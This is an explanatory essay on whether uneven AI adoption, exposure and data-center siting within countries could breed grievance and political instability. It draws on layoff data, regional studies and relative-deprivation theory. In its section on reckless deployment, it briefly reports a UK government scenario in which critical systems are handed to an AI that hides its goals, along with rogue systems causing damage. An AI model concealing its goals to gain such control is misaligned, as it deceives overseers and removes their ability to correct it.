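# Could uneven spread of AI within a country destabilize its politics during a fast transition?

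## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence reaches some places and occupations sooner than others. Within a country, the people who gain from it are often not the people who lose work to it or live next to its infrastructure. Earlier machines also left some regions behind, but mostly over decades. Governments and economists have begun to plan for the possibility that AI will change work within a few years. The question is whether gaps that open so quickly could destabilize a country's politics, and whether the unrest would change how fast and how carefully firms and governments adopt AI.

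Imagine a country with one prosperous city and, three hours away, a region that depends on office work. In the city, lawyers and engineers hand routine tasks to AI, take on more clients and earn more. The region's largest employers, an insurance claims office and a payroll company, stop hiring and halve their staff within three years. An AI company builds a data center, a warehouse full of the computers that train and run AI models, on cheap land outside the region's main town. It employs a few dozen people once the builders leave, and household power bills go up. The region's job losses don't appear in national employment totals, because the city has added as many jobs as the region has lost.

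*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) likewise says that automation in general can cause serious disruption even when the national job total holds steady, and that the disruption is worse when job losses cluster in one region. According to *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), automation affects cities too, but they recover sooner because they move displaced workers into new tasks more quickly.

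The effect on power bills is the least certain. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if developers built all 371 data-center projects announced in Texas, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their representative case, households paid 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Roughly two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for transmission lines. With new gas plants allowed beside the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents.

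The record so far looks milder. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) concludes that data centers modestly lowered average American retail rates between 2015 and 2024. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) compared ZIP codes that had a data center with others that had similar bills beforehand, and found an increase of about $0.90 a month, which could be due to chance. This record doesn't contradict the forecast, which is about a much larger build-out, but residents may have trouble telling which applies to them. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How AI Growth Can Hyper Scale Energy Equity and Affordability* argues that households near data centers seem to be paying much of the cost of new infrastructure, but that opaque rate-setting makes their share hard to assess. A family in the imaginary region might blame the data center for an increase that had another cause, or not realize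 that the data center had raised their bill.

Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber find that American data centers are not systematically located in poorer communities. They expect disputes over location to concentrate in the least densely populated places.

### From a gap to a crisis

Four things have to happen in turn before a region's troubles affect the whole country. The uneven effects of AI have to produce grievance, aggrieved people have to act together, and their action has to destabilize politics. The instability then has to change how firms and governments deploy AI.

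People who argue about AI often fail to separate these steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning on each side of debates about AI risk, records one pessimist's reasoning that profit-driven automation leads to pain in particular communities, and then to regional inequality and political alienation. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, goes further and argues that AI is changing society at a pace that creates "preconditions for political violence", whether or not violent groups use the technology. Even if that is true, it may predict little, because a precondition can last for decades without any violence.

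Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links has a 70% chance of holding if the one before it holds. The whole chain then has about a 24% chance of holding (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24), so a story can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Communities can also restrict AI without political instability, as American towns have already done by enacting moratoriums on data centers through ordinary local politics.

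The first link concerns who uses AI and whose work it affects. *AI adoption* is the actual use of AI by people, firms or public bodies in a place or class. *AI exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or change, whether or not anyone loses work. A lawyer in the city and a claims clerk in the region may have equally exposed jobs, yet the lawyer may get a raise while the clerk is laid off. The clerk's prospects then depend on *adaptive capacity*, a worker's means of coping with job loss, such as savings, transferable skills and other employers nearby.

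There are two kinds of gaps, and they can change independently. *Vertical inequality* is inequality between individuals or households. Economists usually measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one household has everything. *Horizontal inequality* is inequality between groups defined by identity or place, such as ethnic groups or regions. For example, a country might have four households, two in the north and two in the south, with one income of 20 and one of 40 in each region. The regional averages are equal. If both incomes of 40 end up in the north and both incomes of 20 in the south, the Gini coefficient stays at about 0.17 because the same four incomes exist, but the north becomes twice as rich as the south.

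Even a large gap produces no grievance until people judge it to be wrong. *Relative deprivation* is the resentful judgment that one has less than one deserves compared with some standard, and *group relative deprivation* is the same judgment made on behalf of one's group. A clerk who attributes her layoff to bad luck may be poor without feeling deprived in this sense. Her neighbor, who still has his job, may feel group relative deprivation because he is furious about what has happened to the town.

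*Compensation*, meaning payments, retraining or services for those who lose from an economic change, could weaken the link between loss and resentment. One form is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have had to take a worse-paid job. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites an estimate that an American wage insurance program raised participants' probability of employment by 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself. Money may not be enough, though. A writer in the Small Wars Journal points out that people who lose a job also lose status, routine and belonging.

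The next link is *mobilization*, which means people acting together for a political aim, from campaigning and protest to violence. The same article shows how this link can fail. The writer expects displacement to feed a belief that the system is rigged, and fears that some people will take justice into their own hands. But the writer also describes people withdrawing in despair from civic life and from the institutions that might help them, which is bad for a democracy but doesn't mobilize anyone.

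A government that faces unrest over AI can slow AI down, compensate the people who lose out, or suppress them. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and coauthors in which redistribution, repression and regulation of automation trade off against one another. In the model, automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. If that holds outside the model, anger could lead to more policing while deployment continues as before.

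### What counts as instability

Political reactions to AI could take four increasingly severe forms. People may change their votes. They may protest peacefully, with marches, strikes or sit-ins. Some may turn to political violence, from arson at a building site to riots and assassination. In the most severe case, government breaks down, meaning that it can no longer enforce its decisions or that it falls by unconstitutional means.

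*Political instability* means mass unrest, political violence or breakdown of government. A change in how people vote does not count on its own, even if it brings a radical party to power, because elections exist to let voters replace governments. Peaceful protest counts only when it is large and persistent enough to amount to mass unrest, so a one-day march against a data center counts only as mobilization.

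Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence. Researchers who find that voters in automated regions swing toward populist parties still don't know whether those voters will turn violent. They might riot if the party lost, or the party might give them a reason not to. Each step up also demands more of people. Voting takes an hour and is secret, but people who turn to violence risk their freedom or their lives, so far fewer will do it over the same grievance.

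### How fast is fast

A *fast transition* is a period in which AI changes work and power within a few years, faster than laws and welfare systems usually adjust. Two official documents indicate how fast the change could be. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five possible futures, each scored from 1 to 5 on several scales. The scores are relative, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026. A high score for security means that AI systems do what their operators intend and that misuse is less frequent and less severe.

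| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Security | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Considerable opposition; populist parties campaign against AI |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Mixed opinion |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Fairly high trust |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Large protests; AI is the decisive political issue |
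| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Mass protests |

In the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, there are "large and sudden shifts in the workforce" from 2029, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. Since the scenarios describe the world of 2030, most of this happens within a year or two.

The Government Office for Science presents these futures as tools for testing policy. It attaches no probabilities to them and leaves out anything the British government might do in response, including compensation. The protests are therefore assumptions by informed people, which is weaker than evidence that displacement causes protest. Domestic unrest stops at protest in both of the abrupt scenarios. Rapid adoption alone does not lead to protest in these scenarios. Augmented Growth has the same AI capability as Transformation Economy and nearly the same adoption, yet the public stays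 fairly content. The difference is that AI mostly helps workers in Augmented Growth and mostly replaces them in Transformation Economy.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise that the International Monetary Fund held in December 2025 with around 50 participants. The exercise compared two five-year paths that differed only in how fast AI spread. Both assumed that AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. On the gradual path, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow adoption. On the "runaway" path, firms automate across the economy, job losses come early, and the strain may exceed what labor markets and public finances can absorb. Participants also expected cities with innovation hubs to attract capital and talent while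 less equipped regions fell further behind.

The speed of a transition is separate from its unevenness. A gradual transition is in one respect more uneven than a fast one, because lightly regulated industries adopt AI while others hold off. A fast transition could narrow the gap in adoption, as nearly every firm comes to use AI, while making the harm more uneven.

A slow transition is easier mainly because of retirement. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across ages, about 2.5 percent of them retire each year. Suppose a region is going to lose a fifth of its office jobs. Over 20 years, that is 1 percent of the original jobs a year, which employers can manage by not replacing everyone who leaves. Over four years, it is 5 percent a year, twice what retirement covers, so some workers lose their jobs before they reach retirement. A longer transition also gives school-leavers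 time to choose other trades and gives voters several elections in which to demand help before the losses are complete.

Steady technical progress can still produce sudden job losses. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions. If AI follows that pattern, a country might have several quiet years of rising adoption and then most of the layoffs at once. A slow transition can also cause harm. In Slow Burn, the mildest of the British scenarios for jobs, populist parties campaign against AI, and their opposition deters some organizations from using it.

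### Slower is not the same as less reckless

Unrest could change how fast AI spreads or how carefully people release it, and one can change without the other. *Reckless deployment* is releasing or using AI before anyone has adequately checked and reduced its serious risks to others. These are the risks that a system malfunctions or that someone misuses it, for instance to attack a hospital's computers. Job losses caused by a system that works as intended are a real harm from adoption, but they are not part of this definition. If they were, any rapid automation would be reckless by definition.

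Suppose protesters in the imaginary region delay the data center by two years. The company can still run the same model from a site elsewhere, so if the model would help a criminal break into a bank, the delay won't prevent that. The delay might do some good if a shortage of computing power postponed the company's next model and somebody used the extra time for testing. Now suppose every employer in the country adopts a thoroughly tested payroll system within a year. That wouldn't be reckless, even though it would be very fast and might ruin the region's payroll company.

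The British scenarios contain both combinations. Augmented Growth and Take-Off have the same score for adoption, 4 out of 5, but opposite scores for security. In Take-Off, an arms race leads people to dismiss safety concerns and hand critical systems to an AI that is hiding its goals. In Open Frontier, technical progress slows after 2028, yet rogue systems and AI-enabled cyberattacks do serious damage, partly because investors have cut funding for safety research. The security score measures recklessness imperfectly, since it records how systems behave and how much people misuse them, and a careless developer can avoid both problems by luck. It is still enough to show that a government that slowed AI down to calm an angry region could leave the technology's dangers unchanged.

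## Where AI's gains and losses fall within countries

Places within a country can differ in who uses AI, whose work it could change, who owns the gains and who lives near the infrastructure. In the imaginary country, all four differ between the city and the region, but real countries are less neatly divided. Most of the detailed figures are American. In those figures, the most exposed jobs are in rich cities, while the most vulnerable office workers are in state capitals and college towns. The construction boom is happening where land and power are cheap.

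### Who uses AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), which covers Goldman Sachs research, gives the latest share as 25.0 percent. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services.

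Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the surveys up to October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of firms with 20 to 49. The gap seems to be widening. Between December and May, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, and Goldman Sachs still sees slower growth among the smallest.

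Some of the difference reflects the kind of work firms do. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that nearly 4 in 10 businesses in information and professional services use AI, against fewer than 1 in 10 in construction, farming and transportation. Firms with no plans to use AI most often said it did not apply to their work, but roughly a fifth of these firms said they didn't know enough about what AI can do. A roofing company with no use for a chatbot hasn't obviously lost anything, but firms that don't know what AI can do may be missing out.

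In the United States, the share of businesses using AI ranged from 13.5 percent in West Virginia to 27.7 percent in the District of Columbia, about twice as high. These are Census figures for the first half of 2026, which *美國企業AI導入速度不同調 各州使用率差異顯著* (方, 2026) reports from an analysis by the company Resume Now. Arizona was the leading state at 24.4 percent, while Mississippi was at 13.7 percent. California and Texas, both at 20.8 percent, were only slightly above the national figure of 18.9 percent.

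The gaps between American states are closing by some measures but not others. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, reports in its Economic Index that the five heaviest-using states accounted for 30 percent of the country's Claude use in August 2025 and 24 percent in February 2026, adjusted for population. The other states are catching up, but more slowly than before. Anthropic had previously estimated that all states would reach roughly equal use per person in two to five years. At the latest pace it would take five to nine years, and a fast transition could be over by then.

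Equal use might not bring equal benefits either. In the same data, conversations with Claude succeeded about 4 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier, after Anthropic adjusted for task, model and country. These people may have been more skilled to begin with, or they may have learned through practice. If they learned through practice, places that started early have a lead that usage figures don't capture.

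Work on AI is much more geographically concentrated than its use. Thirty metropolitan areas account for two-thirds of American job postings that involve AI, according to *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*, from the Washington research institute Brookings. Brookings cites economists who found that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully across the country, and that the places that pioneer it keep its most skilled jobs for decades. West Virginia could match Arizona in chatbot use long before it has a comparable share of the jobs that come with building AI products.

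The pattern also appears outside the United States. Across its mostly rich member countries, the OECD finds that the leading regions are already global technology hubs, that regions with weaker records of innovation adopt AI later and use it less, and that differences in local skills explain much of the gap. It judges that recent adoption has come more from leading regions pulling ahead than from lagging regions catching up. The American state figures support a less gloomy reading, but they cover only Claude, whose users are unusual.

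In a survey that Anthropic (2026) describes in its June index, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4 percent of American employment. Another 23 percent were managers, compared with 7 percent of all workers. Only 12 percent were women. The company left out infrequent users and couldn't control who chose to answer, so the survey describes Claude's keener users. Even so, the skew is large enough to suggest that AI's heaviest users come from a narrow, well-paid class.

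### Better agents, and more of them

A count of AI users gives equal weight to a person who asks a chatbot for recipes and a firm that runs a thousand automated workers. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue that this distinction will matter more as people turn to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They describe three kinds of unequal access. Some people can't get or operate an agent at all. Others have a worse agent, which reasons less well or can't connect to the databases and software it needs. And some can afford only one agent, while a richer rival runs many in parallel.

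They give two reasons why this differs from older gaps in access to computers or the internet. First, a person with many agents is more like someone with a staff than someone with a better tool. Second, agents can compete directly with each other. If a tenant's cheap agent negotiates with a landlord's expensive one, the tenant may get a worse deal than if neither had used AI, even though a survey would count both tenant and landlord as AI users.

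Widely available agents could also narrow gaps within a country by filling in benefit forms, comparing prices and doing work that once required an expensive lawyer. Several studies of AI as a tool have found that it helps less experienced staff most. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this would hold for agents that run whole workflows with little human input.

They offer a framework and do not measure how unequal access is. Anthropic's June index contains an indirect sign that access is unequal. Conversations about work typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing, measured by text processed, as those about work typical of the worst-paid third. People in the conversations about well-paid work also took more turns, so they seemed to be getting more out of AI while staying involved in the work.

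### Whose work is exposed

Older automation mostly replaced routine physical and clerical work. In the United States, it disrupted small, less educated communities in the South and the industrial Midwest more than big cities. Generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images, is best at research, programming, analysis and drafting, which well-paid people do in city offices. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts* therefore finds nearly the reverse pattern. In San Jose, at the center of the technology industry, 43 percent of workers could see AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas.

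The figure averages 35 percent in the country's most urban counties and 30 percent in its rural ones, a smaller gap than those examples suggest. Differences within a state can be wider. In California, the figure ranges from 26.7 percent in mountainous Mono County to 42.8 percent in Santa Clara County, which contains San Jose.

In a later Brookings analysis, *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) compared AI exposure with votes. They started with a score for each occupation, which Anthropic had estimated from how people use Claude. The score gives tasks that people hand over to Claude twice the weight of tasks they do with it. They then averaged the scores in each county, weighting each occupation by its local employment.

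For example, if office jobs score 40 percent and manual jobs 5 percent, a county where 30 percent of workers have office jobs and the rest have manual jobs scores 15.5 percent (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5). A county where only 10 percent have office jobs scores 8.5 percent. A claims clerk has the same score in both counties, so a county's score reflects only its mix of jobs, not how quickly its employers have adopted AI.

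Of the 100 counties most exposed to AI, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and those 62 hold 75 percent of the group's population. Most American counties voted Republican, so 62 is far more than chance would produce. Democratic states also tend to be more exposed, with scores of 13 to 17 percent in states such as Massachusetts, New York and California, compared with 10 to 11 percent in Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. Swing states vary. Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed states, while Nevada ranks last.

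Muro and colleagues attribute the correlation to where people with certain skills work. They warn against concluding that AI is pushing people toward the Democrats, or that these counties are about to lose jobs. County results also don't show how exposed workers voted, although Muro and colleagues cite separate research which found that Democrats are more likely to hold exposed jobs. Because the exposure scores come from the use of one product, Claude, they reflect adoption as well as exposure, and they may exaggerate the exposure of programmers, who were early and heavy users.

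The places most exposed to AI are still not always the ones that use it most. New York is among the most exposed states, and Manhattan is among the most exposed counties. Yet BKReader's *New York AI Adoption Remains Below National Average* reported in September 2026 that the share of New York businesses using AI had grown that year but remained below the national average.

### Who could cope with losing a job

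High exposure is less alarming for people who could easily find other work. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, scored 356 occupations on adaptive capacity, based on how much money workers could access quickly, how well their skills transfer to growing occupations, the population density where they work, and their age. Age matters because older people have more trouble finding new work. Among Americans who lost jobs in the recession that began in 2007, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44.

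About 37.1 million workers are in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. About 26.5 million of them have above-median adaptive capacity, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

About 86 percent of the 6.1 million workers are women. Most are office clerks, secretaries, receptionists or medical secretaries, with modest savings and skills that don't transfer easily. They make up the largest shares of employment in smaller cities, especially in the Mountain West and Midwest. Their shares are high in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. People don't usually think of these places as left behind by technology.

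These areas also depend far less on vulnerable jobs than a steel town does on its steelworks. Workers who combine high exposure with low adaptive capacity make up between 2.4 and 6.9 percent of the workforce, depending on the metropolitan area. If all those jobs disappeared, the loss would be serious but spread thinly across the country. An area as dependent on back offices as the imaginary region would be unusual. Many of the vulnerable clerks presumably work for universities and state governments, which might cut staff more slowly than a private insurer.

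The reassuring figure of 26.5 million is more doubtful in a fast transition than in a slow one. Manning and colleagues relied mostly on evidence from local layoffs, after which workers could move into similar jobs elsewhere. They caution that the index may be less informative if AI hits related occupations at the same time. A programmer's transferable skills help much less if the other jobs that use them are disappearing too, and living in a big city helps little if all its employers are cutting the same kind of work. The index also leaves out the loss of meaning and identity that can come with losing a job. It gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so an experienced programmer of 56 in a small town may be much worse off than her score suggests.

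### Who owns the gains

Income from AI goes to workers as pay and to owners as profit. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of the income from production in the United States, and that share has declined since about 2000.

The decline alone doesn't show that AI is responsible, since it began long before firms used AI widely. Profits can outgrow pay for many reasons, and the pay figure includes the salaries and bonuses of highly paid AI engineers. But one would expect a falling share if firms were replacing labor with equipment, and Sharp and colleagues think that agents able to run entire business processes could speed up such a shift.

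Investment is already moving in that direction. According to Lichtenberg, companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of the country's output. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that AI was taking the money for particular jobs, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. A company can cut staff to pay for computers that don't yet do their work.

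Shareholders will lose money if AI investments disappoint. If the investments pay off, the gains will go mainly to shareholders, who are richer than average and can live anywhere. Some of those gains will reach ordinary workers through pension funds, but very little may reach the towns beside data centers or the cities where software replaced workers.

### Who has lost work so far

The most widely quoted count of job losses comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the layoffs that employers announce and the reasons they give. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that American employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts from January through October 2026, about 20 percent of the total. The only reason cited for more cuts was economic conditions. Another 20,992 cuts in November brought the AI-attributed total to 142,393, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍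 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI varied widely by month, with 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October. Total announced layoffs were 41 percent lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The cuts attributed to AI amount to roughly one job in a thousand.

Employers have reasons to blame job cuts on AI even when it isn't the cause. Investors may prefer to hear about automation than about falling sales, and Cameron quotes a researcher who thinks executives use AI as a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes an economist at Lightcast, a company that analyzes job data, who sees no sign in that data that AI is replacing workers en masse. In a Census Bureau survey that Garcia Luna describes,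 about 96 percent of the businesses using AI reported no effect on their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest were evenly split between increases and decreases.

The count could also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that employers never advertise and departments that shrink as people leave. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic sells Claude and interviewed its own customers, so this is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it suggests examining hiring as well as layoffs. As of June, Goldman Sachs's own model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. At that rate, the loss would be 132,000 a year, which is similar to the announced cuts, though the two figures measure different things.

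On balance, the losses so far are real but small, and the layoff count is a better guide to which industries are changing than to how many people AI has displaced. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger as saying that in November insurers and makers of consumer products joined technology companies in citing AI as a reason for layoffs.

Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives total layoffs, whatever the reason. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. Ohio led the states with 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The totals don't show how many of Ohio's cuts involved AI. But if insurers and manufacturers keep citing AI as a reason for cuts, the losses will move away from the technology hubs, where workers are best able to find other jobs. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble plans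 to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, so some of the losses may fall on factory workers, who score as fairly safe on measures based on chatbots.

### Who lives with the infrastructure

The AI boom has so far meant more work for some workers. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in the kinds of construction that data centers require has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction. This is more than the 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI that the bank has counted since May 2023, though the comparison is loose because the first number is an estimate of above-trend employment and the second is a count of announcements. The people involved also differ, and a laid-off marketing assistant can't easily become an electrician. An electrician's job at a data center also ends when the building is finished.

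These construction jobs matter more when the rest of the labor market is weak. In November, American employers as a whole cut 6,000 jobs, while specialty contractors on nonresidential buildings added 8,800. A town might therefore benefit from AI, but only during the two or three years of construction. Some of the workers will come from elsewhere and take their wages home.

A data center can serve customers across the country, so nearby residents put up with it whether or not they use AI. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber find that data centers don't systematically end up in poorer communities, so the divide probably isn't simply between rich users and poor hosts. They expect disputes to concentrate in sparsely populated places. Jobs there tend to be less exposed to AI, so the people who object most to data centers may have little reason to fear for their own work. Voters have already rejected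 data centers in nearly all the local ballots on them in 2026.

A programmer in Seattle and a homeowner beside a construction site could therefore both turn against AI for largely unrelated reasons. The table below shows where several groups stand. The entries on profits and on clerical workers' use of AI are inferred from people's occupation and pay. One person can belong to several groups, as a lawyer with a large stock portfolio does.

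| Group | Use of AI | Exposure of their work | Ability to cope with job loss | Share of AI's profits | Data centers nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established professionals in big cities | High | High | Mostly good, unless many related jobs go at once | Some, through savings and company shares | Varies |
| Young technology workers | High | High; their unemployment is already above that of technology workers overall | Mixed: youth helps, but savings are often small | Usually little | Varies |
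| Clerical workers in small cities | Probably moderate | High | Poor | Little | Varies |
| Construction workers on data centers | Low | Low | Depends on the next project | Wages while building lasts | They work on the site |
| Rural residents near data centers | Low on average | Below average | Often poor, with few employers nearby | Little | Yes |
| Large shareholders | Varies | Matters little to their income from shares | Good | High | Can usually live elsewhere |

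## When people resent falling behind

People's circumstances are a poor guide to how satisfied they are. During the Second World War, the American sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed soldiers and found that men in the Air Corps were more frustrated about promotion than military policemen, even though the Air Corps promoted its men much faster. Stouffer reasoned that soldiers compared themselves with others in their own branch. An airman who hadn't been promoted knew many similar men who had, while a military policeman in the same position knew few.

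*Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (Pettigrew, 2015) describes a second case. Black soldiers in southern camps were more satisfied than those in northern camps, despite segregation in the South. Stouffer argued that they compared themselves with the Black civilians around them, not with Black soldiers in the North, whom they never saw. He called the idea relative deprivation. He never measured the feeling directly, and later researchers came up with hundreds of conflicting measures.

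The people who gain least from AI may therefore not be the ones who resent it most. A claims clerk in the imaginary region probably compares herself with other clerks and her neighbors, and rarely with the founder of an AI company. Walker and Smith note in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research* that most working women likewise compare themselves with other working women rather than with male colleagues.

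The British sociologist W. G. Runciman defined the idea more strictly in 1966. Under his definition, people are relatively deprived of something if they lack it, see that others have it or that they once had it themselves, want it, and think they could feasibly have it. A clerk who has lost the job she had last year may well be relatively deprived of that job, but not of an AI engineer's salary if she never imagined earning one.

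Runciman also distinguished between individual and group deprivation. Someone who feels personally deprived might take a second job, go back to school or steal, while someone who resents what has happened to a whole town has more reason to join a protest.

In Pettigrew's account, resentment develops in three steps. People make a comparison, conclude that they or their group are worse off, and then judge the difference to be unfair.

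### A number for the gap

Yitzhaki (1979), in *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*, turned the idea into an index. Runciman had argued that a man is likelier to feel deprived the more colleagues he sees win promotion while he waits. Yitzhaki applied this reasoning to each unit of income that a person lacks, and gave the unit more weight the more people have it. This amounts to adding up how far every richer person's income exceeds one's own, and dividing by the whole population:

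D = (1/n) × the sum of (richer person's income − own income)

Suppose five people have incomes of 40, 40, 60, 60 and 100. Someone with 40 lacks the 20 units between 40 and 60, which three of the five people have, and that adds 12 to her score (20 × 3/5). She also lacks the 40 units between 60 and 100, which only one person has, and that adds 8 (40 × 1/5), for a total of 20. If AI then raises only the top three incomes by half, to 90, 90 and 150, her score more than doubles to 42 (50 × 3/5 + 60 × 1/5), even though her own income hasn't changed.

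| Person | Income before | Score before | Income after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two poorest | 40 | 20 | 40 | 42 |
| Each of the two in the middle | 60 | 8 | 90 | 12 |
| The richest | 100 | 0 | 150 | 0 |

The scores of the two people in the middle also rise, even though their pay has gone up by half, because the richest person has pulled further ahead of them.

Yitzhaki proved that the average score equals average income multiplied by the Gini coefficient. In the example, average income rises from 60 to 82 and the Gini coefficient from about 0.19 to 0.26, so the average score rises from 11.2 to 21.6. A country can therefore become both richer and, by this measure, more deprived. This would happen even if AI raised every income by half, which would leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. The poorest person's score, for example, would rise from 20 to 30.

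The index measures the gap better than it measures how people feel about it. Yitzhaki assumed that people compare themselves with the whole society, though he noted that Runciman thought they used narrower groups. If the person on 40 compares herself only with the other person on 40, her score is zero both before and after the gains. The index also doesn't depend on which of the people above her get the money. She would still score 42 if the richest person got the entire gain of 110, though she might well resent that more than a raise for three of her neighbors.

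### When expectations run ahead

People measure themselves by more than income. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the American political scientist Ted Gurr defined relative deprivation as a gap between the goods people think they are entitled to and the goods they think they can get and keep. Besides material goods, he counted status, family, friends and the belief that one has a place in society, according to the textbook chapter *Ted Gurr Relative Deprivation*.

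Gurr described three ways for the gap to open:

- In *decremental deprivation*, expectations stay the same while people's means of meeting them shrink. A payroll clerk expects the secure career her mother had, but the employers are leaving.
- In *aspirational deprivation*, expectations rise while means stay the same. People in the region see what AI has done for the city and start to want the same.
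- In *progressive deprivation*, both rise together for a while, and then the means fall behind. A young programmer's prospects improve every year until companies stop hiring juniors.

The last pattern resembles the J-curve, which the political scientist James Davies proposed in 1962. According to Davies, revolution is most likely when a long period of rising expectations and satisfaction gives way to a short, sharp reversal. People have learned to expect improvement, so the gap between what they expect and what they get quickly becomes intolerable. His examples included the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. Walker and Smith point out that the American urban riots of the 1960s also came after a period of economic and political gains for minorities.

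A researcher who starts from revolutions can easily find cases that fit a curve. Pettigrew cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who instead followed collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and found no support for the J-curve. *Income Growth and Revolutions*, a statistical analysis of 150 countries between 1919 and 2003, found that revolutions did occur more often after J-curves and after decremental deprivation, but largely because both patterns include an economic crisis. Low short-term growth raised the probability of attempted and successful revolutions, and the more elaborate patterns added little beyond that.

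If that is right, a sudden slump in the imaginary region would be dangerous whether or not a boom came first. But the historical evidence comes from countries whose whole economies were doing badly. A fast transition could combine rapid national growth with a local collapse, and national growth figures can't show how people react to that.

### Hope first, anger later

People can also welcome others' success when they take it as a sign that their own turn is coming. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) describes a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts to move, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect to move soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, they begin to suspect foul play, and some become angry enough to cross illegally into the other lane.

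This *tunnel effect* arises because people know little about their own future income. When a neighbor does well, they take it as a sign that they will too, and for a time their hope outweighs their envy. The economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote the main text on the effect, compared this tolerance to a credit that people extend because they expect the gap to narrow, and that eventually falls due.

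Hirschman cited a 1961 survey of residents of Rio de Janeiro's favelas, or shantytowns. Nearly half said their situation had worsened over the previous five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most said the growth of industry had benefited people like themselves, mainly because friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found jobs. People in China also seemed generally satisfied with rising inequality, according to Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and Its Relevance for China* (2018), though it was unclear how long that would last.

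The person whose income is 40 sees others' pay rise by half and thinks she has an even chance of getting the same raise, to 60, next year. Her expected income is now 50 (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40), so she feels better off. A year later she hasn't had the raise and lowers her estimate of the chance to one in four, which makes her expected income 45. Eventually she gives up and expects 40 again. Her pay has stayed at 40 and her score on the index at 42, but she has gone from hopeful to disappointed, and she may now think that somebody cheated her.

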